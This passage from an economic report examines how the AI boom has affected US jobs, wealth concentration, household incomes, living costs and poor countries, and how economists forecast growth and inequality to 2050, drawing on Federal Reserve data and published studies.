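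Payroll records also leave out many of the people whom AI might affect first. ADP's data doesn't include a freelance illustrator who loses half of her clients, a student who gives up on programming because jobs seem scarce, or a graduate who has never had a job.

The studies mostly cover the years up to 2025, when people used AI mainly as a chatbot or an assistant. Agents that complete long tasks on their own could have a different effect, and it would take time to appear in the statistics because companies need to reorganize before they can run with fewer people. Even a fairly fast change could be hard to see at first. If AI removed 0.5% of US jobs in a year (around 800,000), ordinary ups and downs in hiring could be just as large.

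Some effects of fewer junior jobs will take a decade to appear in pay data. If companies train fewer programmers now, experienced ones may be scarce in the 2030s and earn more, unless AI can do their work by then. The young people who missed that training would earn less than those experienced programmers.

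## Wealth records: who has gained from the AI boom so far

The richest 1% of US households held a record 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, and the bottom half held 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Both figures come from the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, a quarterly series that began in 1989.

### How the Federal Reserve estimates wealth shares

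The Fed estimates every quarter how much stock, housing and debt all households have in total. It measures how these are distributed among households only every three years, when it surveys a sample of families. *The Distributional Financial Accounts* (Batty, Briggs and colleagues, 2019) describes how Fed staff combine the two sources. They first adjust the survey so that it covers the same assets as the national totals, for example by adding an estimate of pension rights. Next they estimate each group's holdings for the quarters between surveys and project them for the quarters after the latest survey. Finally, they divide each national total among the groups in proportion to these holdings.

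The Fed's wealth data can't show whether the very richest own more AI stocks than other rich people, because the Fed assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks. The economist Eric Zwick raised this problem in an interview with Osmonbekov (2026) for *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*. For example, if the top 1% owned half of all stock in the last survey and rising share prices then added $10 trillion to households' wealth, the Fed would credit the top 1% with roughly $5 trillion, whichever companies' shares went up.

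The second-quarter figures came out on September 18, about three weeks before the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reported the results of its latest survey. So they are probably projections from the 2022 survey, and the Fed may revise them. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the Fed described wealth inequality as "little changed" between the two surveys. If so, the top 1%'s revised share could be below 32.5%.

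### Gains at the top and the bottom

The table divides US households into five groups by wealth. The averages and some of the stock shares are calculated from the Fed's totals, and the stock shares for the two middle groups are approximate.

| | Average wealth per household | Share of all wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $204 million | 15% | 25% |
| Rest of the top 1% | $26 million | 17.5% | 26% |
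| Next 9% | $5.5 million | 36.4% | 36% |
| Next 40% | $980,000 | 28.8% | 12% |
| Bottom half | $63,000 | 2.3% | about 1% |

The dollar amounts match the reported shares. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) puts the bottom half's wealth at $4.28 trillion, or 2.3% of the nearly $186 trillion that all households own. Osmonbekov's figures for the top 1% add up to about $60.4 trillion, or 32.5%.

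Since the end of 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1% has risen from $13.4 trillion to nearly $28 trillion, and the wealth of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%. But Ensign and Lahart (2026) note in *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* that the bottom half gained more than any other group in percentage terms, because home values rose and the government paid pandemic relief. Its wealth must therefore also have more than doubled, though from a very low base. The top 0.1% gained $14.5 trillion, over three times the bottom half's total wealth today. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

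The bottom half has still not regained its earlier share of wealth. That share was 3.5% in 1989 and 4.1% in 1992, then fell below 1% after the housing crash.

### Why estimates of the top share differ

The richest 10% of households hold about 69% of US wealth, according to the Fed's quarterly data. That is between Barr's two figures for the top tenth, 59% and nearly three-quarters.

Such differences arise partly because sources define wealth differently. Suppose a survey finds $100 of wealth and the top tenth own $75 of it. If statisticians add $15 of pension rights, and the top tenth hold only $5 of those, their share falls to $80 out of $115, or 70%. The Congressional Budget Office put total US wealth in 2022 at $199 trillion, according to Pringle (2024). That is more than the Fed's accounts show four years later, so the two agencies can't be measuring the same thing. The Fed itself publishes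 two totals, and the $195.9 trillion that Megaw (2026) gives for the second quarter of 2026 in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* is probably the one that includes nonprofit organizations such as universities.

Ranking households by income instead of wealth also lowers the share, because some people with large fortunes, such as retired business owners, have modest incomes. This might explain Barr's 59% figure.

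Estimates of the very richest people's wealth often start from tax returns, which show income from assets but not what the assets are worth, so researchers have to assume a rate of return. If someone reports $1 million of interest, an assumed return of 2% implies assets of $50 million, while 5% implies $20 million. Bach (2019), in *The 400 Richest Americans Own a Greater Share of Wealth*, reports that the economist Gabriel Zucman put the top 0.1%'s share of wealth at close to 20%. Princeton University (2021) describes a study by Smith, Zidar and Zwick that estimated it at 15.7% for 2016.

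### Who owns stock

The wealthiest 1% of households owned 50.9% of stocks and mutual funds in the second quarter, and the bottom half owned 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's share at 1.1% in the first quarter and in each of the three quarters before. The difference is more likely due to a revision or a change of definition than to the share halving in three months. With either figure, the bottom half gains almost nothing directly when share prices rise.

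Stocks make up more than half of the top 0.1%'s assets. The rest of the top 1% have more of their money in real estate and retirement accounts, which is the main reason they have fallen behind.

According to Morgan Stanley research described in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the highest-earning fifth of households hold $49.8 trillion of stock, six times their yearly labor income of $8.3 trillion. The bottom 40% hold $1.7 trillion, slightly less than their yearly labor income of $1.8 trillion.

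Morgan Stanley estimates that a top-earning household needs its shares to rise by 4% to make up for a 1% fall in pay. If such a household earns $200,000 and owns $1.2 million of stock, a 1% pay cut costs it $2,000 a year. A 4% rise in its shares adds $48,000, which covers the loss if the household can spend about 4% of that gain each year. By the same reasoning, a household in the bottom 40% with average holdings would need its shares to rise by about 25%.

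Many low earners have far less than this average. The bottom 40% by income own more than twice as much stock as the bottom half by wealth, so much of the low-income group's stock probably belongs to retired people with savings. Households over 55 hold 79% of all stock. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that stock gains have made families headed by someone 75 or older the wealthiest, while the youngest families have lost wealth since 2022. The young workers most likely to lose entry-level jobs to AI therefore own very little of the stock that AI has made more valuable.

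### The largest new fortunes

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026. The listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). Early in the year, CBS News had put his fortune at $668 billion. A trillion dollars is about 0.5% of US household wealth. But much of Musk's fortune comes from rockets, satellites and electric cars, and nobody can say exactly how much of it he would lose if investors lost interest in AI.

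SpaceX listed at a value of $1.77 trillion, and Anthropic listed five months later at $1.5 trillion. Smith quotes Benson's estimate that Anthropic's seven controlling co-founders together own about 10% of the company. By that estimate, their stakes were worth about $21 billion each at the offer price and about $31 billion each at the December 3 price.

Employees own about 17% of Anthropic and a charitable fund owns 5%. Outside investors such as Amazon must own nearly all of the remaining two thirds. Much of Anthropic's value therefore reaches households through other companies' shares and investment funds, so it goes mostly to people who already own a lot of stock.

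Success among AI companies is also very uneven. Smith lists eight smaller AI companies, each worth between $22 billion and $50 billion. Together they are worth about $276 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's value at the offer price.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

Most of the increase in the top 1%'s share of wealth since 1990 happened well before ChatGPT. The share was 22.5% in 1990, according to CT Mirror (2026), and had reached about 31% by early 2019, as Batty and colleagues reported at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) describes the share as level in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then rising again, mainly because of three years of strong stock gains. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) shows 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024, 1.7 percentage points below the latest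 figure.

The recent rise in wealth inequality at the top has been too fast to come mainly from saving. In mid-2026, the average household in the top 0.1% was 7.7 times as wealthy as the average household in the rest of the top 1%, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. By the Pareto rule, 1/ζ for wealth rose from about 0.61 to 0.66 in those six and a half years. That is much faster than in Moll and colleagues' model, which leaves out changes in share prices. According to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026), the top 1% lost $0.3 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 and gained more than $5 trillion in the second.

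AI's share of the stock market's rise is a matter of judgment. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose about 95% between the end of 2022 and mid-2026. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related stocks to provide nearly 40% of the index's earnings growth this year and next. If AI also caused 40% of the rise in share prices, and households' stocks rose as much as the index, then without AI households would have about $12.6 trillion less, and the top 1% would hold 31.1% of wealth instead of 32.5%. The true effect could be larger, because investors may have bid up AI stocks by more than their earnings grew.

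Causes other than AI contributed too. Morgan Stanley's Michael Gapen found that profit margins outside finance rose in the second quarter mainly because companies raised prices while their costs barely changed. Higher margins lift share prices whether or not a company uses AI.

Interest rates have been high, which usually holds stocks down, so they can't explain the stock rally. But Zwick points out that high rates have slowed the housing market. Middle-class families have a much larger share of their wealth in homes than the very rich do, so the slowdown left them further behind. If Krugman is right that data centers are pushing interest rates up, AI is partly responsible for this effect too.

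CT Mirror expects President Trump's tax cuts to further raise the top 1%'s share of wealth. The direct effect is slow. If the top 1% saved an extra $100 billion a year because of lower taxes, that would be about 2% of their gains in the second quarter of 2026. Tax cuts can also raise stock prices immediately by leaving companies with more profit, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of enthusiasm about AI.

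### Whether AI stocks are a bubble

Anthropic's offer price valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Amodei's scenario of multi-trillion-dollar fortunes assumed a ratio of ten. If investors eventually value Anthropic like a mature company, at perhaps 25 times yearly profit, it would need to earn $60 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. Its adjusted operating profit is running at about $10 billion a year. If the higher profit takes five years to arrive and investors want a 10% yearly return, Anthropic would need to earn about $97 billion a year by then to justify a value of $1.5 trillion today.

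Anthropic could conceivably earn that much, since its revenue grew twelvefold in a year. But most of its market value is based on forecasts of future earnings, and the Fed counts that value as wealth, just as it counts a paid-off house.

Shares in established companies have more profit behind them. International Business Times reported that S&P 500 profits were set to rise more than 30% in the third quarter, with AI companies dominating the growth. But some of these profits depend on the same forecasts. Suppose an AI developer raises $10 billion from investors every year and spends it on Nvidia's chips. At its current margin, Nvidia earns $6.7 billion a year from those sales, which adds nearly $170 billion to its market value at 25 times profit. If investors stop funding the developer, both the profit and the added market value disappear.

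Households also hold more of their wealth in stocks than in earlier booms. The share was a record 33% at the end of 2025, compared with about 30% in 2021 and 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A crash would therefore cost households more, though the high share doesn't show that one is coming.

Zwick doubts the gap within the top 1% is permanent and suspects it reflects "very specific economic shocks" more than a deep change in the economy. The gap also widened sharply between 2003 and 2007, just before the financial crisis.

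### What a fall in stocks would do to top shares

The insurer Allianz estimates that a 25% fall in the S&P 500 could cost US households about $27 trillion, or 14% of their wealth (Randall, 2026, *US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk*). A 25% fall in the stocks and funds in the Fed's category would cost them only $16 trillion, so Allianz must also be counting losses on other assets, such as retirement accounts. The table shows how wealth shares would change if only those stocks and funds fell.

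| Fall in stocks | None | 15% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | 15.0% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 12.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of wealth | 32.5% | 31.5% | 30.7% | 28.6% |
| Bottom half's share of wealth | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Loss to the top 1% | – | $4.9 trillion | $8.2 trillion | $16.5 trillion |

A 25% fall would return the top 1% to roughly their share in late 2024. A 50% fall would undo the whole rally since 2022, but they would still hold a far larger share than in 1990. Wealth was already concentrated before the AI boom. The boom has concentrated it somewhat further, and most of the concentration would remain even after a severe crash.

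If the AI stocks crashed and others held up, people with most of their money in one AI company would lose much more than the table implies. The Fed's quarterly data would largely not show this until the next survey, because the Fed would divide the loss among all stockholders.

The bottom half's share of wealth would rise in each case without these families gaining any money, and a recession could leave them much worse off. Allianz expects a 25% fall to take two percentage points off US economic growth in 2027. Home prices matter more to these families than stocks. If a family has a $250,000 mortgage on a $300,000 house and the house loses 15% of its value, the family's wealth falls from $50,000 to $5,000. Losses like this are why the bottom half's share collapsed after the housing crash, even though rich households lost more dollars.

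### Whether new fortunes replace old ones

The Fed counts whoever is in the top 0.1% in a given quarter and doesn't follow the same families over time. If a software heir loses $300 million and an AI engineer gains the same amount, the top group's share of wealth stays the same. Zwick thinks there may be a lot of this movement as some companies grow and others shrink.

Even so, newly rich employees can't explain much of the rise at the top. A household needed $45.8 million to be in the top 0.1% in 2022, and the threshold is now probably near $70 million. Benson estimates that at a $2 trillion valuation, about 940 Anthropic employees would have more than $100 million on average. If they had $200 million each and all joined the top 0.1%, they would displace 940 households with about $70 million each, because the group has a fixed size of about 137,000 households. The group would gain $188 billion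 and lose $66 billion, raising its share of US wealth by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Most of the increase so far has gone to people who were already rich. About $10 trillion of the top 0.1%'s gains since 2019 came from stocks and mutual funds. Ensign and Lahart describe a typical member of the group as an heir living off investments or the owner of several car dealerships. Such people gain from AI because they own shares in large companies.

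Charitable giving could reduce the total later. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which at the December 3 price would move about $170 billion from the seven controlling founders to charities. The Fed would stop counting that money as household wealth, but the founders might still decide how to spend it.

### Other countries

European households have gained less from rising markets than North American households. Randall reports that financial assets grew by 6.9% a year in North America over the past decade, compared with 3.9% in Western Europe. At those rates, $100,000 grows over ten years to $195,000 in North America and $147,000 in Western Europe. Western Europeans saved slightly more relative to what they already had, but they keep less of their money in stocks and other securities. Rising asset prices produced only 36% of the growth in their assets,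 compared with 71% in North America.

This fits the view that share prices are behind the recent American gains, though it covers ten years, including a long period before the AI boom. It also doesn't show how wealth is divided among Europeans. Worldwide, the consulting firm Capgemini found that fortunes of at least $30 million grew by nearly 10% in 2025, while those between $1 million and $5 million grew by less than 8%, according to The Daily Beast's *Wealth of the Super Rich Explodes as Mere Millionaires Play Catch-Up*. If that gap of about two percentage points a year continued, the larger fortunes would take roughly 35 years to double relative to the smaller ones. In the United States, the wealth of the top 0.1% grew by nearly a quarter relative to that of the rest of the top 1% in six and a half years.

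## Living standards: whether average and typical households are better off

Most households own little or no stock, so their living standards depend mainly on pay, prices and whether they can find work. Output per hour at US businesses rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but average hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.7% in the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*. Pay did not recover in October, according to the bureau's *Real average hourly earnings for all employees were unchanged in October*.

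### Output, pay and household income

The Harvard economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This implies a GDP of roughly $34 trillion, or nearly $100,000 per person and about $245,000 per household. The median household receives about a third of that household average. Inequality explains only part of the gap, because GDP also includes money that households do not receive as cash, such as profits that companies keep and spending to replace old equipment.

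The median in the table comes from the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The other household figures come from Contreras's *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (2026).

| | Latest level | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | – | +2.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) |
| Average hourly pay | – | −0.7% (year to September 2026) |
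| Median household income | $87,460 | +2.6% (2025) |
| Median household income after tax | $76,060 | +3.1% (2025) |
| Income at the 90th percentile | $261,300 | +1.7% (2025) |
| Income at the 10th percentile | $20,010 | no significant change (2025) |

If hourly pay had kept up with output per hour, it would be nearly 3% higher, or about $1 an hour more for someone who makes $35. This gap is consistent with the falling labor share. However, the pay figures leave out benefits and stock awards, and the rise in oil prices hit consumers especially hard.

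The household figures look better partly because they stop at the end of 2025, before that rise in prices. CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* reports that median household income was the highest on record that year, but only 2.5% above its 2019 level. Output per hour grew by about 12% over nearly the same period. If the median had grown as fast, the typical household would have about $8,000 a year more, though this comparison is rough because many households are retired and the two series adjust for inflation differently. Most of the gap opened before 2022, when the median fell to $81,460. The median has since risen by 7%, but AI can't explain all of that rise, because incomes were also recovering from the pandemic and high inflation.

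In 2025 incomes in the middle grew more than incomes at the 90th percentile, which doesn't fit the idea that the rich are taking all the gains. But the Census Bureau leaves capital gains out of income, so these figures miss the main way AI has enriched people so far. The poorest households also did worse on another measure. Equitable Growth (2026) reports official estimates that real income rose by 1.5% in 2025 for the poorest fifth of households, compared with 2.1% overall.

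Incomes were already becoming more unequal before AI could have had much effect. From 2009 to 2024, they rose by nearly 30% at the top, 20% at the median and 17% at the bottom, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

### How much AI has added to output

Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, to estimate what GDP would be without the data-center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The main reason is that companies import about three quarters of what they buy for data centers, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $7.5 billion on foreign equipment, it directly adds $2.5 billion to US GDP.

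Rising share prices roughly double the effect, because they lead shareholders to spend more. With that spending included, Furman estimates that GDP is about 0.6% higher and the unemployment rate 0.3 percentage points lower. The extra GDP is about $200 billion a year, or $1,500 per household if divided equally, and the lower unemployment rate means about half a million more people have work.

Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure, Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that AI investment contributed less to growth after subtracting imports. Furman also thought the economy would still have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps making up half of the lost growth.

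All of these estimates are about demand. As Krugman argued, a boom in one industry crowds out investment in others when the economy is near full employment. Investment outside data centers and computing has already fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. A lasting rise in living standards requires people to produce more per hour, and Furman left such gains out of the simulation. He thinks these gains have probably begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

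Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view a few months earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity still appears small, since most companies use it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Imas disagreed in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, written in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data. He saw the revision as a sign that AI's benefits had reached the national figures.

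Output per hour can rise without new technology, because workers have more equipment or because companies push existing staff and machines harder. Total factor productivity measures what remains after accounting for equipment and labor. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a version that also adjusts for how hard companies use their resources grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. This is evidence against a large AI effect, but it doesn't prove there was none. Companies may be spending staff time learning to use AI, which lowers measured productivity now and could raise it later.

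Output per hour rose faster in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 3.6%. The rate for the whole year was 2.1%, so the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%. Newsroom America reports that manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter. A few more quarters like the third would strengthen Imas's case considerably.

### What free AI services are worth

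GDP counts most things at the price people pay, so it misses much of the benefit of a free chatbot. If a family used to pay $50 for tax advice and now gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, GDP records $50 less spending on advice, even though the family still has the advice and can spend the $50 on something else. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it consumer surplus.

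Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of accepting p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·ln p))

The median value is the offer that half of users would accept, e^(−α/β). The average is the area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer, from $0 to $500. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by 12 gives a yearly total.

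| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Collis used the same method to estimate the 2024 total at $97 billion. The latest estimate in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* is $183 billion, for July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all the growth in those months came from new users.

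The latest total is about 0.5% of GDP, nearly as much as Furman's estimate for the data-center and stock booms together. But a small group receives most of it. Half of March's users, 58 million people, valued AI at about $11 a month ($138 a year) or less, so they received at most $8 billion of the $172 billion total, less than 5%. Because 44% of adults didn't use generative AI at all, the median adult is near the bottom of the range of users and gets well under $11 a month in value from it.

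Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how much people valued AI was linked most strongly to how often they used it. Income had only a weak link, and a college degree had no significant link. So among people who use AI, the benefit of using it depends much less on money than the benefit of owning AI stocks does.

The total could be too low, because 12% of respondents in March refused even $500. If all of them would have held out for $1,000, the average would rise by $60 a month and the total by $83 billion a year. The total could also be too high, because the choices were hypothetical and people who take online surveys may be unusually keen on AI. A quarter of the users surveyed had access to a paid subscription, equivalent to about 14% of adults. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9% paid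 for a major AI service. Employer-paid subscriptions would explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

Some of the value may also benefit individual users without making society better off. For example, a job applicant might want $200 to stop using AI while everyone else keeps using it, but if all applicants stopped, each would have the same chance of getting the job as before. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, so part of the value they place on it may already be included in their pay.

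Users will keep more of the surplus if AI companies can't raise prices. Egan and colleagues expect competition to leave users a large share, because they are very sensitive to price and only 20–45% of subscribers stay with a provider for a year. Users would keep less if one company's models became much better than the rest.

### Housing, electricity and other costs

A higher average income doesn't help everyone if richer households compete with the rest for something scarce. In a town with 100 rented houses, no room to build more, and 100 families on equal incomes, AI might double the incomes of 20 families, raising the average by 20%. If those families bid up rents by 10%, the other 80, who spend 30% of their income on rent, would lose the equivalent of 3% of their income. Adjusting everyone's income by a single price index can hide this, because the index reflects average spending and many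 poorer households spend a larger share of their income on rent.

*Get used to the K-shaped economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics estimates AI has raised US household wealth by more than 7%, mostly for people with high incomes. This wealth could raise housing costs, but the evidence that it has is less direct. The AI boom also comes with higher interest rates, which hold down house prices for now, but renters could pay more in a few years because builders canceled apartments this year.

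Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up prices on the world's most beautiful beaches but to take no interest in ordinary family homes around Kansas City. On that view, housing costs should rise most where AI employees live, such as San Francisco, and a national average would show little of the increase.

Poverty measures show more generally how costs can cancel a rise in income. The official poverty rate fell slightly in 2025, to 10.2%. Contreras reports that the supplemental rate, which accounts for taxes, benefits, housing, and work and medical expenses, stayed at about 13.1%. Medical bills alone pushed 7.7 million people below the supplemental poverty line, so housing was only one of the pressures. These figures don't show that AI caused the lack of progress.

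Data centers could affect households more directly through electricity bills. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects 183 gigawatts of new US data centers by 2032 and calculates that the planned buildout would need at least as much electricity as all American homes use. If power companies can't expand supply fast enough, everyone will pay more. Regulators can limit the increase by making data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need. Where a utility has spare capacity, a large new customer can help cover its fixed costs.

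Furman thinks electricity would probably be cheaper without the boom, but his remark doesn't measure the difference. Even a modest increase would matter to poor households. If a household pays $150 a month for power, a 10% increase costs it $180 a year, which is 0.9% of income at the 10th percentile and 0.07% at the 90th. It is also more than the $138 a year that the median user gets from AI.

Memory chips have already become more expensive, which Carollo and colleagues link to data centers. Phones and laptops also use memory chips, so people who never use AI may be paying more for their devices because of the AI boom.

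### Jobs from construction and high earners' spending

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, argued at Davos in January 2026 that people who make money from AI spend some of it in ways that employ others. *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer* (Bove, 2026) reports that she said AI already enhances about one job in ten, and that people in those jobs earn more and spend more on local restaurants and other services. This spending raises demand for low-skilled workers, and total employment seems to increase slightly.

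Earlier research on San Francisco gives some support. It found that each new technology job led to 4.4 other local jobs, for people such as cooks, shop assistants, teachers and dentists. The national effect is probably smaller, since some of those people would otherwise have worked in another city. Conversely, if AI eliminates a well-paid programming job, the restaurants and shops that depended on that salary lose business.

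More work doesn't guarantee a better standard of living, either. Suppose a waiter in a city full of AI company employees earns $45,000 a year and gets a 5% raise, which adds $2,250. If those employees also push up the waiter's $2,000 monthly rent by 10%, the rent rises by $2,400 a year, which is more than the raise.

The IMF found that two groups miss out. Middle-income workers whose jobs AI doesn't enhance are falling behind in pay, and young people are losing the entry-level tasks that used to start their careers. Innes McFee, who runs Oxford Economics, doubts that spending by the rich can do much for low earners. McFee told Pringle that low earners' real wages will rise only when low-skilled work itself becomes more productive. This seems too strong. A barber today cuts hair about as fast as one did fifty years ago but can earn more, because barbershops have to compete with other employers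 for staff. Georgieva's argument depends only on that competition, which would weaken if people who lost office jobs to AI started looking for service jobs.

Construction workers could also gain. Krugman wrote in the fall that "hardly any of the benefits" of AI reach regular Americans, and pointed out that spending on nonresidential construction has been flat despite the boom. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that construction employment has risen since late 2022, especially in the trades that data centers need, and that real wages in construction have risen since mid-2022.

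Both can be right. Furman reports that nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13% over the past year, and factory construction by 22%, so an electrician may have more work while a warehouse construction crew has less. Part of the increase in jobs that Smith describes also came before data-center spending took off in mid-2024, so AI can't explain all of it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that only about a third of a data center's cost goes to the building and its power supply. Most of the rest pays for computing equipment, much of it imported.

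### Whether poor countries would catch up

"Average" could also mean the world average, and most people live in countries much poorer than the United States. Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers but very little equipment, so importing machines and modern methods could raise output quickly.

Trammell and Patel discuss an argument by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) that AI could stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones. Suppose a rich country has $200,000 of capital per person and a poor one has $10,000. Today, an extra machine can add more in the poor country, because so many people there work without one, provided the country has the schools and institutions to make use of it. If machines no longer need workers, an extra machine produces about the same amount in either country. If both countries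 also save at the same rate, their capital grows at the same rate, and the rich country stays 20 times as rich.

A poor country can grow richer even if it can no longer catch up with a rich one. If capital grew by 10% a year in both countries, the poor one would pass the rich one's present level in about 31 years. But this describes the country's average, and people there who own no capital would depend on their government or on wages that machines were pushing down. The government would have few large AI fortunes to tax, since most of the owners live elsewhere.

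Natural resources are a partial solution for poor countries. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil, not their workers. But natural resources earn too small a share of the world's income to make most poor countries rich, even if those countries owned all of their own resources. Foreigners often own part of them, including about half of South Africa's.

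The case for optimism is that AI could supply expertise, which poor countries lack even more than machines. An AI system that gives good medical advice could save many more lives in a village without a doctor than in a rich city with good ones. Copying the system costs little, especially if it uses an open-weight model. According to Bove, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, told the Davos panel that AI could lower trade costs and raise productivity by 40% by 2040, but only if poor countries adopt it as widely as rich ones.

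The trial of an AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya suggests that access to AI may not be enough on its own. Medical advice from AI, for example, does little good if a village can't get the medicine. Poor countries may gain most from AI that comes with other investment, which is what they find hardest to attract.

These two arguments mostly apply to different periods. Cheap expertise makes workers more productive as long as production still needs them, while Korinek and Stiglitz address what happens when it no longer does. A poor country could therefore grow unusually fast for a while and then stop gaining on the rich ones. Some poor countries may never have the period of fast growth. A country that earns much of its foreign income from call centers and outsourced programming could lose those customers to AI long before robots can replace its farmers and builders.

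## Forecasts of growth and inequality

Most economists expect AI to make the typical American household somewhat richer and the richest tenth a good deal richer. The best evidence is the March 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours and experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than those in an ordinary poll.

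### Three scenarios and the economists' numbers

Respondents first estimated how likely AI was to reach each of three levels by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of the programming jobs that would take that person up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.

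In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI. AI systems can finish years of research in days or months and manage companies as well as very good chief executives, while robots can do housework and fix plumbing anywhere in the world. AI must be able to do these things as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but the scenario doesn't require many companies to use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They forecast the US economy under each scenario and also gave a best guess that allowed for all three. The table shows their median forecasts.

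| | Starting point | 2030, best guess | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, best guess | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income | $80,600 | $84,000 | $87,000 | $93,200 | $100,000 |
| Top 10%'s share of wealth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

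Growth is an average over the five years before each date. Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The starting points for income and wealth are from 2023, and the others are from 2025. Incomes are in 2023 prices, so the forecast for 2030 is lower than the $87,460 the Census Bureau reported for 2025. The wealth shares come from a different series than the Federal Reserve's, in which the top tenth holds about 69% of wealth.

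The rapid case would be a big change, but most of its numbers have precedents in US history. Growth averaged about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the top tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. The top tenth's share rose by 10.5 percentage points between 1985 and 2013, compared with a rise of 8.8 points between 2023 and 2050 in the rapid case. Economists therefore expect AI that outperforms people at most work to concentrate wealth about as fast as it concentrated over the past generation.

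In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would take a long time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers.

The AI experts were more optimistic about growth but less optimistic about ordinary households. In the rapid case, they expected growth of 5.3% a year by 2050, a labor share of 40% and a median income of about $95,000. Their best guess for median income across all scenarios was $96,000. So the group that expected the most growth from rapid AI didn't expect it to raise the typical household's income, although a difference of $1,000 means little with only 43 answers.

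### How median income can rise while the labor share falls

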